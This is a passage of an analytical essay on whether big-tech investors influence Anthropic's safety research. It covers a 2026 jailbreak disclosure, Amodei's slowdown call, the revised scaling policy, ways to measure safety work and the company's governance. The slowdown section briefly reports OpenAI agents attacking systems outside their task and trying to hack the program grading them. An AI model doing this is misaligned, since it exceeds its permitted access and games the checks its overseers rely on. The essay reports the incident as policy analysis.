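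Anthropic kept both limits and challenged the designation in court. If investors without votes were pressing for a settlement at Anthropic's expense, they didn't get one. But the pressure seems to have been fairly weak. Of the six investors Mathews interviewed, one thought the company had taken the wrong position, while another said Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost Anthropic money.

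Holding firm also had commercial benefits. Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store, and some investors told Reuters that Amodei could no longer give in without alienating employees and new customers. It may also have helped that many early investors had chosen Anthropic partly for its stance on safety. Mathews notes that these investors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and takes a strong interest in AI risk. Safety explains Amazon's investment less well, because Amazon also wanted a large customer for its chips.

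Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI official said OpenAI's limits were the same as Anthropic's, but OpenAI reached an agreement and Anthropic didn't. The labs' leaders and their relations with the administration explain that difference better than their shared investors do.

### The warning about Fable 5

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the company had repeatedly said they were too dangerous for general release. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Within two days, Amazon's researchers found a way past some of the safeguards (a jailbreak).

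Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the weakness, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Jassy mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models.

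The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw its models. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

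Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could get the same results from other available models. It said that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading labs. White House adviser David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Another official said no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability.

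Anthropic seems to have been judging what the jailbreak had revealed, while officials were judging what the model could do without its safeguards. A small gap in the safeguards matters more if the model is very dangerous without them, so Anthropic's earlier warnings about Mythos made its case harder to argue. But experts told Herrera and Nolan that every current model can be jailbroken in some way, so a demand for perfect safeguards would be impossible to meet.

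Amazon has said little about its motives. Its spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't share details of those discussions. There are at least three ways to interpret what it did.

Jassy may have acted out of concern about safety. Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government, and Jassy's comments to Bessent also covered other labs. But Anthropic had at most two days to respond before officials knew. Security researchers usually give a company longer to fix a flaw before they tell anyone else, although they may move faster if they think attackers could already be using it.

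Amazon may also have wanted to hold back a competitor, since a long ban on Anthropic's best models would have made it easier for Amazon to catch up. Amazon's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, admitted that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

But the ban was also likely to cost Amazon money. Suppose Fable 5 would have earned Anthropic a profit of 10 while it was offline and paid Amazon a sales fee of 2. With a stake of about 15%, Amazon would lose 1.5 through its shares and 2 in fees. To gain from the ban, it would need to make more than 3.5 from customers who switched to its own models, but these were well behind Fable 5, so people who wanted Fable 5 were unlikely to choose them. Amazon also owns shares in OpenAI, which might have won some of those customers, but it would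 receive only a small part of OpenAI's gain. Google had more to gain from the ban than Amazon, because its Gemini models were a closer substitute. Nellis reports that other technology leaders raised concerns too, but doesn't name them.

Amazon may have been answering questions from officials. Politico quoted an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and the spokesperson's statement suggests the same. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy raised the subject himself. Both accounts could be partly right, since officials encouraged the second call even if they hadn't asked for the first. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the government's request.

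Whatever his motive, Jassy could have made the call without Amazon's stake in Anthropic, because it depended on having researchers who could test the model and officials who would listen to him. Microsoft or a large bank might have had both without owning any of Anthropic. The episode is better evidence of the political influence of large technology companies than of what a minority stake gives an investor.

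The government had other reasons to act. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly removed a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to Semafor, officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, though the evidence for this was unclear. Jassy's warning seems to have triggered the decision, but the administration might well have restricted the models later without it.

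### The call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI progress, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

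Amodei thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps. First, labs would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said the second would require coordination across the industry, and some of it would need government support to be legal.

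Nvidia, which has committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic, opposed the slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at the same San Francisco conference as Amodei on 15 September and told AI companies to "run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang also saw no need for new laws and said companies should simply wait to release a product until they know it is safe, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. He therefore opposed a general slowdown but not testing before a release.

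Huang may sincerely think that a slowdown is a mistake, but his company also has a strong commercial reason to oppose one. If a lab spent less on computing, Nvidia, like a cloud company with a small stake, would lose far more as a supplier than it would gain as a shareholder.

Shareholders that don't sell computing to Anthropic might welcome lower spending on it. Primack's *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (2026) mentions a cynical argument that slower development would improve Anthropic's finances by reducing that spending. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) also gives a commercial reason for slowing down, that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be a good sales pitch. The investor Michael Burry described the calls for a slowdown as "self-serving" and suggested that they could hide slowing growth. But Anthropic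 has promised its suppliers large minimum payments, so it couldn't save much on computing in the short run.

Anthropic's other incumbent investors didn't join Nvidia's opposition. In an internal memo, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported broader outside testing and warned that companies must take time to make AI safe. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wrote from his own X account that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", though this wasn't necessarily Google's position. Still, Nvidia's opposition doesn't represent the view of large technology companies in general.

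The slowdown call didn't seem to put off new investors either. According to Primack, Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public was still on course and investors were as keen as before. Primack also suggests that Anthropic might use the safety debate as an argument for going public, because listed companies have to be more transparent.

Anthropic carried out its one unilateral commitment despite Huang's opposition, and independent evaluators have since begun work there. This step costs Nvidia nothing, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would resist its investors when their income was at stake. Limits on development would be a better test, and Anthropic was reluctant to adopt those alone. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that most of the plan has to apply to the whole industry. He also finds that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve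 AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors without this.

These statements are hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning that recursive self-improvement should proceed "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic may be anticipating its investors' wishes and telling them what it thinks they want to hear. Competition is a simpler explanation. A lab that slows down alone will fall behind whether its shareholders are cloud companies or pension funds. Amodei had said from the start that he wanted a coordinated slowdown so that companies would not have to give up their commercial advantage.

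In November, the month Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei said that Anthropic had voluntarily taken several steps toward these rules, but he rejected a complete stop or pause as neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the essay also revealed a training delay. If Anthropic delayed the training for safety reasons, it accepted a commercial cost of the kind that Huang had argued against.

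### The revised scaling policy

Anthropic had made a less demanding change to its rules seven months before the slowdown call. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had based the protections its models needed on their abilities. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards. The company had committed to pausing training or delaying a release if its safeguards fell behind.

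Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update the policy has had. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which the company will grade itself. Anthropic must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

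Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision:

- **The thresholds were hard to apply.** Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available.
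- **Governments had done less than it hoped.** Anthropic had expected its policy to help build support for regulation, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- **The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company.** It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

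Anthropic was more direct about competition in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, where it attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The Wall Street Journal also blamed competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks this explanation leaves a lot out but is broadly right. He adds that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

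None of these explanations mentions investors. That is only weak evidence that they played no part, since a company is unlikely to announce that it weakened a safety rule to please its shareholders. Anthropic also raised $30 billion in the same month, and in April Google and Amazon agreed to invest up to $65 billion more between them. Part of Google's money depends on revenue targets. A lab preparing for such a deal could have changed its rules without anyone asking it to.

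Other facts make this less likely to be the main cause. The Singaporean state fund that helped lead the February round listed safety research first among the uses of the money, and its announcement contained no sign that it objected to the old policy. Investors had also funded Anthropic for more than two years while the pause commitment was in force. The technical problem with the thresholds was also real, because a rule is hard to follow if it depends on a measurement nobody can make.

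Competition and investment are also difficult to separate, because a pause that sent customers to competitors would make those revenue targets harder to meet. But a lab with only pension funds as shareholders might well have removed the commitment too, since it would face the same competitors and its founders and staff would still own shares that would lose value if it fell behind.

### Effects on the research itself

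So far, the disputes have mostly concerned Anthropic's products and policies. The most direct disruption to its research came from the export controls, which covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the order barred even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research and development. It presumably affected some of the lab's safety researchers.

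The controls lasted less than three weeks, and the government imposed them for its own reasons, so they were an interruption rather than a change of agenda. The negotiations could have had a longer effect. In June, Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were working on a joint way to judge when a jailbreak was seriously dangerous. If Anthropic moved people to that work from research on whether models conceal their aims, Amazon's warning would have indirectly redirected some of its safety research, even though the number of safety researchers stayed the same. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this, and better research on jailbreaks would be useful in any case.

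The scaling policy may have had more effect on which safety research was done. Anthropic calls the old version a "forcing function" because it made safeguards a condition of training and releasing new models. To meet its requirements, researchers developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons.

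Suppose a new model would earn a lab 10 a month, and its researchers need four months to finish the safeguards. A larger team could finish in two months but would cost an extra 15. If the lab can't release the model until the safeguards are ready, the larger team brings in an extra 20 and is worth paying for. If the lab can release the model immediately, the larger team's only financial benefit is the accident losses it prevents by finishing two months sooner. If those losses would be 6, the lab will keep the smaller team even if nobody objects to the research.

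Anthropic hopes that its public roadmap will create similar pressure. Its goals include unconventional research on information security, a largely automated way of finding weaknesses in its models, and checks that Claude behaves as its constitution says it should. Large corporate customers would value better security, but none of these goals looks like a request from a cloud company. The roadmap may even support research that the old thresholds did not require. Unlike under those thresholds, Anthropic doesn't have to hold back a model if it misses one of these goals, though it does have to admit the miss publicly.

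In his first essay, Amodei also promised to "redouble" Anthropic's work on safety and alignment. He wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks but gave no figure, and the phrase could still apply if Anthropic cut that share by a quarter.

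## Measuring a lab's safety research from outside

Amodei gave no number for the "substantial fraction", but Anthropic has published a figure for one week of 2026, when about 6% of its research computing went to safety (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Outsiders can also count a lab's papers, staff, vacancies and departures, and compare successive versions of its safety policy. To detect redirection, they need a measure that is comparable before and after an investment.

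### Computing power

A single week may be unusual. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of computing a week for safety research and 94 for other research, so safety's share is 6%. If a large training run raises the other research to 144 units one week, safety's share falls to 4%, although safety research still uses 6 units.

The percentage also depends on what is counted in the total. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers made up at most 27% to 38% of its spending on computing. If research made up 65%, then 6% of research computing would be about 4% of all computing. OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team covered only the computing it had secured by mid-2023. Gan also cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because these percentages are shares of different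 totals, comparing 6% with 20% doesn't show that Anthropic does less than a third of what OpenAI promised.

The share of a lab's computing power that goes to safety research can fall while the amount grows. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a running collection of data on the labs, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold each year. If its computing power also grew fourfold in a year while safety's share fell from 6% to 3%, safety researchers would have twice as much computing power as before. An investor's money could explain both the growth and the smaller share.

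Someone also has to decide which computing counts as safety research. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Separating safety research from capabilities research is harder, partly because good safety research can make a model more capable. A cloud company could therefore know exactly how much computing a lab uses but not how much of it goes to safety.

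Safety results also don't rise or fall in proportion to computing. In Gan's model, half of what a lab normally learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, because researchers also learn from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of computing from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan assumed the model's values rather than measuring them, but if they are roughly right, a large cut in safety computing would do less damage than its size suggests.

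### Staff, vacancies and departures

Outside estimates of safety staff are rough. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone at the AI companies who focuses on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Any such estimate depends on whom it includes. An engineer who builds filters to block dangerous questions might count as safety staff, product staff or both.

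Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. Twenty safety researchers with a large budget for agents may now get more done than fifty without one.

Job advertisements are easier to count. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the labs' open roles in early March 2026. Research roles made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

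These figures fit the view that the labs are becoming more commercial, but they don't show that research is shrinking. If a lab advertised 20 research jobs out of 100 one year and 36 out of 300 the next, research's share of its openings would fall from 20% to 12%, even though the number of research openings nearly doubled. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with many openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet.

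Ownership can distort the comparison too. Google's existing sales staff sell Gemini, so DeepMind has little need to advertise sales jobs. Research would make up a larger share of DeepMind's openings than of an independent lab's even if the two labs did the same research.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists jobs it considers relevant to AI safety. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports fewer of these openings at OpenAI over a year and more at Google DeepMind. If full ownership by an incumbent discouraged safety hiring, one would expect the reverse. However, 80,000 Hours also says that employers may not advertise jobs for very experienced people, and a lab that has just filled its vacancies will advertise fewer jobs.

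A single job advertisement is even weaker evidence. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 a year for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. OpenAI evidently valued the work, but the hire could have filled a new post or replaced someone who left.

Departures attract more attention than hires. If a safety team of 40 loses ten people and hires fifteen, it has grown, but the public may hear only about the ten who left. A resignation also isn't always evidence that a lab changed its research. Turner, for example, resigned from DeepMind over a military contract.

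### Counting papers by topic

Papers show more about the content of research than job titles do. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on technical research aimed at preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. The papers were published between January 2022 and July 2024, and each was assigned to one category.

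| Category | What the researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including for tasks that people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
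| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a model's pursuit of power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report accurately what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with a known fault in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
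| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 |

The largest category includes methods that also make chatbots more helpful, so a purely commercial developer would probably have done some of the same research. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. They expected companies to have little reason to expand work on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model might alarm the public, invite regulation and face more liability after an accident because it had known about the danger.

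Any company that sells AI models has these incentives, whoever owns its shares. A lack of papers on model organisms therefore suggests investor influence only if the number fell after an investment. Commercial incentives alone do not seem to account for Anthropic's 12 interpretability papers, since Delaney and colleagues thought most customers would barely notice such work. They suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain its interest.

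A count of zero papers on a topic can result from the search method. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites, as well as preprints with certain words in the title and a first author who worked for one of the three labs. They point out that their rules excluded relevant work DeepMind had published on multi-agent safety, including a set of tests called Melting Pot. The first version of the study also left out some papers because of an error in their code, which they later corrected.

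### Company and university research

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, which they divided into eight categories: testing, alignment, risks after deployment, ethics and bias, safety of AI agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security.

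They divided credit for each paper among its authors. If nine of a paper's ten authors worked for Anthropic and the first author worked at a university, Anthropic received 0.9 of a paper. Under Delaney and colleagues' rule, Anthropic would receive no credit unless the paper also appeared on its website. If a lab began lending researchers to university projects, its safety research could therefore seem to fall under Delaney and colleagues' rule but hold steady when credit is divided.

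After this adjustment, 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' papers were about safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly deal with models before release. Universities wrote most of the papers on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for problems that arise when people use AI, such as false medical information or manipulation. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with these problems. The universities wrote 53 papers on misinformation and the companies wrote 8, a much wider gap than in their total output. None of the companies' six papers on behavioural risks, such as flattery and persuasion, covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

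Commercial incentives could explain this pattern, because research on harm a product is already doing could hurt its sales or help people sue the company. But Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that emphasises catastrophic risks from future AI. Labs whose founders held that view would study models before release no matter who invested. And only 6% of the universities' papers covered the neglected areas, even though the universities had no chatbot to protect. The companies' reluctance to study harms from their own products can therefore explain only part of the gap.

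The sample of safety papers depended heavily on the criteria Strauss and colleagues used. They first kept every paper with a word such as "safety", "control", "evaluation" or "trust" in its title or abstract. An AI model then rejected about two-thirds of these papers. Titles can be just as misleading to someone sorting by hand, because a "robustness" paper may be about hostile attacks or only about customers' spelling mistakes.

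Their data on individual labs are also incomplete. The main database contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from Anthropic's website. They also found that the data were missing a version of an important OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by 73%. The omission makes detailed comparisons between labs unreliable, but it doesn't weaken their finding that company papers are unusually influential.

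Publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Google's need to protect Gemini is one possible reason. However, Strauss and colleagues also found notable declines at Microsoft and three of the universities, which did not share DeepMind's publication rules. Some of DeepMind's decline may therefore reflect a wider trend or gaps in the database. Someone who looked only at DeepMind would probably attribute too much of the decline to Google.

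Neither team could count unpublished research. Delaney and colleagues note that labs may keep robustness work secret because publishing it would help attackers. The amount of unpublished work can also change over time. If a lab did 20 safety projects every year but published 15 of them before an investment and 10 afterwards, a paper count would suggest that its safety research had fallen by a third.

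### Policies and outside ratings

Successive versions of a lab's safety policy show which commitments it has added or dropped. They are much weaker evidence about its research, because a lab can weaken a promise to delay a release while its researchers continue the same work. Anthropic's 2026 policy removed one reason to fund safeguards, but no published figures on staff or computing show whether the company then spent less on them.

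The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Because these companies have different owners, the change, like the Pentagon contracts, is unlikely to come from any one investor.

The index also ranks the companies. Between editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company can fall in a ranking because others improved, so anyone studying an investor's effect would need to look at the underlying scores and check that the grading hadn't changed.

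### Too little data from before the investments

Both sets of papers begin after Google bought DeepMind and Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, so neither covers those labs' research before the deals. OpenAI's 2019 breakdown of its staff is from about the right time, but it is a single count and can't show a trend.

Anthropic is the most promising case. Amazon first invested in it in September 2023, and Delaney and colleagues covered about 20 months before the investment and ten months after it. But they found fewer than one paper per lab per month on average, so a before-and-after comparison would involve very few papers in most categories, and one slow project could change the result.

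Strauss and colleagues' data extend 18 months past Amazon's investment. But Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and a young lab's research changes quickly for many reasons. The data also end before the much larger investments of 2026.

Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which may help measure the effects of later investments. But OpenAI already had Microsoft as a shareholder when Amazon and Nvidia invested, so a change in its hiring afterwards would reflect the effect of adding more large technology companies as investors, rather than the effect of the first one.

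### Comparing labs over the same years

A better study would follow one group of labs that took money from an incumbent and another group that did not, starting several years before the investments. Suppose safety's share of research computing falls from 12% to 8% in the first group and from 11% to 9% in the second. The share fell by 4 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of the investments is a drop of 2 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new competing product.

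The small number of labs would be a serious problem. Imagine six labs, three of which take new stakes from incumbents. There are 20 ways to choose three labs from six:

(6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

The clearest possible result would be for the three labs with new stakes to have the three largest falls in safety research. If the stakes had no effect and any three labs were equally likely to have received them, this would happen by chance one time in 20, which is a p-value of 0.05. Researchers often treat 0.05 as the highest p-value that counts as significant, so even this result would only just qualify.

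This one-sided test looks only for falls, but investors' money might increase safety research. A two-sided test, which allows for both possibilities, would give a p-value of 0.10. The one-sided p-value would also rise to 0.10 if the labs with stakes had the first, second and fourth largest falls. If researchers tested five unrelated measures, they would have about a 23% chance of finding a perfect pattern in at least one by luck.

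More years of data would make each lab's change easier to measure, but there would still be only 20 ways to assign the stakes. With eight labs and stakes in four of them, there would be 70 possible assignments, and a perfect pattern would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.014.

Even that calculation assumes that the investment could just as easily have gone to any of the labs, which selection effects make unlikely. The study would need to check whether the two groups' research was already diverging before the deals.

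Suitable labs for the second group would also be hard to find. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have incumbent owners or investors, and Meta is itself an incumbent. Mistral has had a partnership with Microsoft. A lab with no incumbent shareholder may still rent computers from an incumbent or train on an incumbent's chips. If suppliers influence research too, incumbents would have some effect on both groups, and the comparison would understate it.

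The remaining candidates for comparison may be too different from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to Mistral, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. A lab that does little safety research has little to cut, so it can't show what Anthropic would have done without Amazon and Google. DeepSeek also works under a different government.

Comparing projects within each lab might be more practical. Researchers could check whether work that might cost the investor money, such as longer testing before a release, shrank more than work that probably wouldn't, such as interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for drugs because they had records of thousands of projects. AI labs publish no such records. Projects at one lab also share managers, so a hundred of them would provide much less evidence than projects at a hundred separate companies.

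### The most useful disclosures

Labs could supply much of the missing data with little effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research. It describes the number of researchers and the division of computing power as relatively straightforward for companies to track. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more work. Publishing these figures by research area could also help outsiders follow safety research.

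The most useful disclosures would be:

- Safety staff in each research area every year, with part-time work counted proportionately and hires and departures listed separately.
- The computing power each research area used over the whole year, as an amount and as a share of the lab's total.
- How many safety papers researchers submitted for internal approval, and how many the lab approved, delayed or refused.
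- How long the lab tested each major model before release, and whether a contract or funding target set a deadline.
- Which large safety projects the lab ended, and where their staff and computing power went.

The staff and computing figures matter most because outsiders could use them to compare labs and track changes over time. The approval figures would show how often labs withhold results. A lab could release these totals without revealing the contents of a dangerous or commercially valuable paper.

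Labs would need to keep their categories fixed or recalculate earlier years' figures whenever the categories changed. If they reported alignment science and alignment capabilities separately, outsiders could see a move toward product work that would not show up in a single safety total. An independent auditor could check whether the labels on a sample of projects matched their content.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so it now has to publish regular accounts. These will include its total research spending, but accounting rules don't require a separate figure for safety research. If labs start publishing safety figures in 2027, those figures will cover only the period after the major investments. To show what changed, labs would also have to reconstruct earlier figures from payroll records and computing logs, going back to at least 2018 for OpenAI and 2021 for Anthropic.

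## Protections against investor influence

Until labs publish figures like these, outsiders have to rely on rules that limit an investor's power or force a lab to disclose what it is doing. Few rules do both. For example, a voting rule can stop a shareholder from closing a safety team, but if the team closes anyway, the rule won't help anyone find out why.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

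Anthropic's main protection against shareholder influence is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds one special share, which lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors but gives it no claim on profits. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with the fifth seat empty.

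The trustees fully control only three of their four board seats. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that they need the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove the fourth director. Other shareholders elect the remaining three directors, and the founders have a majority of those votes. If the trustees and founders disagreed about the fourth director, the board could split three against three.

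The founders have a majority because their special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve the arrangement in September. Even if Amazon persuaded every public shareholder to back a resolution to cut safety research, the resolution would get 49.9% of the vote and fail.

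Seven co-founders own the company that holds this share, and any four of them can decide how it votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares. Amazon and Google would have no say even then, because their shares carry no ordinary votes. The share lapses once the group has included fewer than three of the founders for 90 days. The founders can also name ranked successors in confidence, according to Dina (2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*), so outsiders may not know who is next in line.

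Even after the founders' share was gone, the structure would slow a hostile shareholder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the board in any year.

These arrangements block an investor's formal power over Anthropic, but they do much less to limit informal pressure. Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees can choose directors and give advice, but managers would not need to ask them before closing a team that studies concealed aims. It is also unclear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*,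 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board.

The trustees get some information that outsiders don't. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give them advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That could alert them if a cloud company tried to obtain such a model. The post mentions no similar notice for cuts to research, and the trustees have no duty to tell the public what they learn.

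### Who can overrule the trustees

The Trust's legal designers wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could act against the trustees as a check on their power, and that the required majority would grow over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The essay *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* later objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. It also argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. If investors can abolish the Trust, it gives little protection against their influence.

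According to loops, the version of the company's charter in force in October 2026 contained no clause that let shareholders override the Trust. Turning the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent and a large majority of several classes of shareholders. However, the separate agreement that governs the Trust was still secret, and loops presumed that it gave shareholders some way to dissolve the Trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also stressed the undisclosed terms.

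After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of share, which votes only on certain limited matters. If this is right, the essay's criticism of the Trust still applies, but the threat comes from the founders and employees. Amazon and Google could not overrule the trustees with their own shares, so they would have to persuade the founders and employees to do it. The Trust would therefore protect Anthropic's research better from cloud companies than from Anthropic's own leaders. But founders and employees own shares too, and at OpenAI in 2023 many employees sided against the directors when their shares were about to lose value.

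Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its members have experience in health, security, economics and science, but they might not notice a change in a safety team's aim if the team kept its name. The members could ask researchers for help, or appoint directors who know what to look for. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of a drug company's chief executive and a former White House official.

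Investors have no say in who becomes a trustee. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and trustees serve renewable one-year terms. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees. Membership has also changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined as two founding trustees left. By October, Lichtenberg's list of trustees no longer included Cuéllar.

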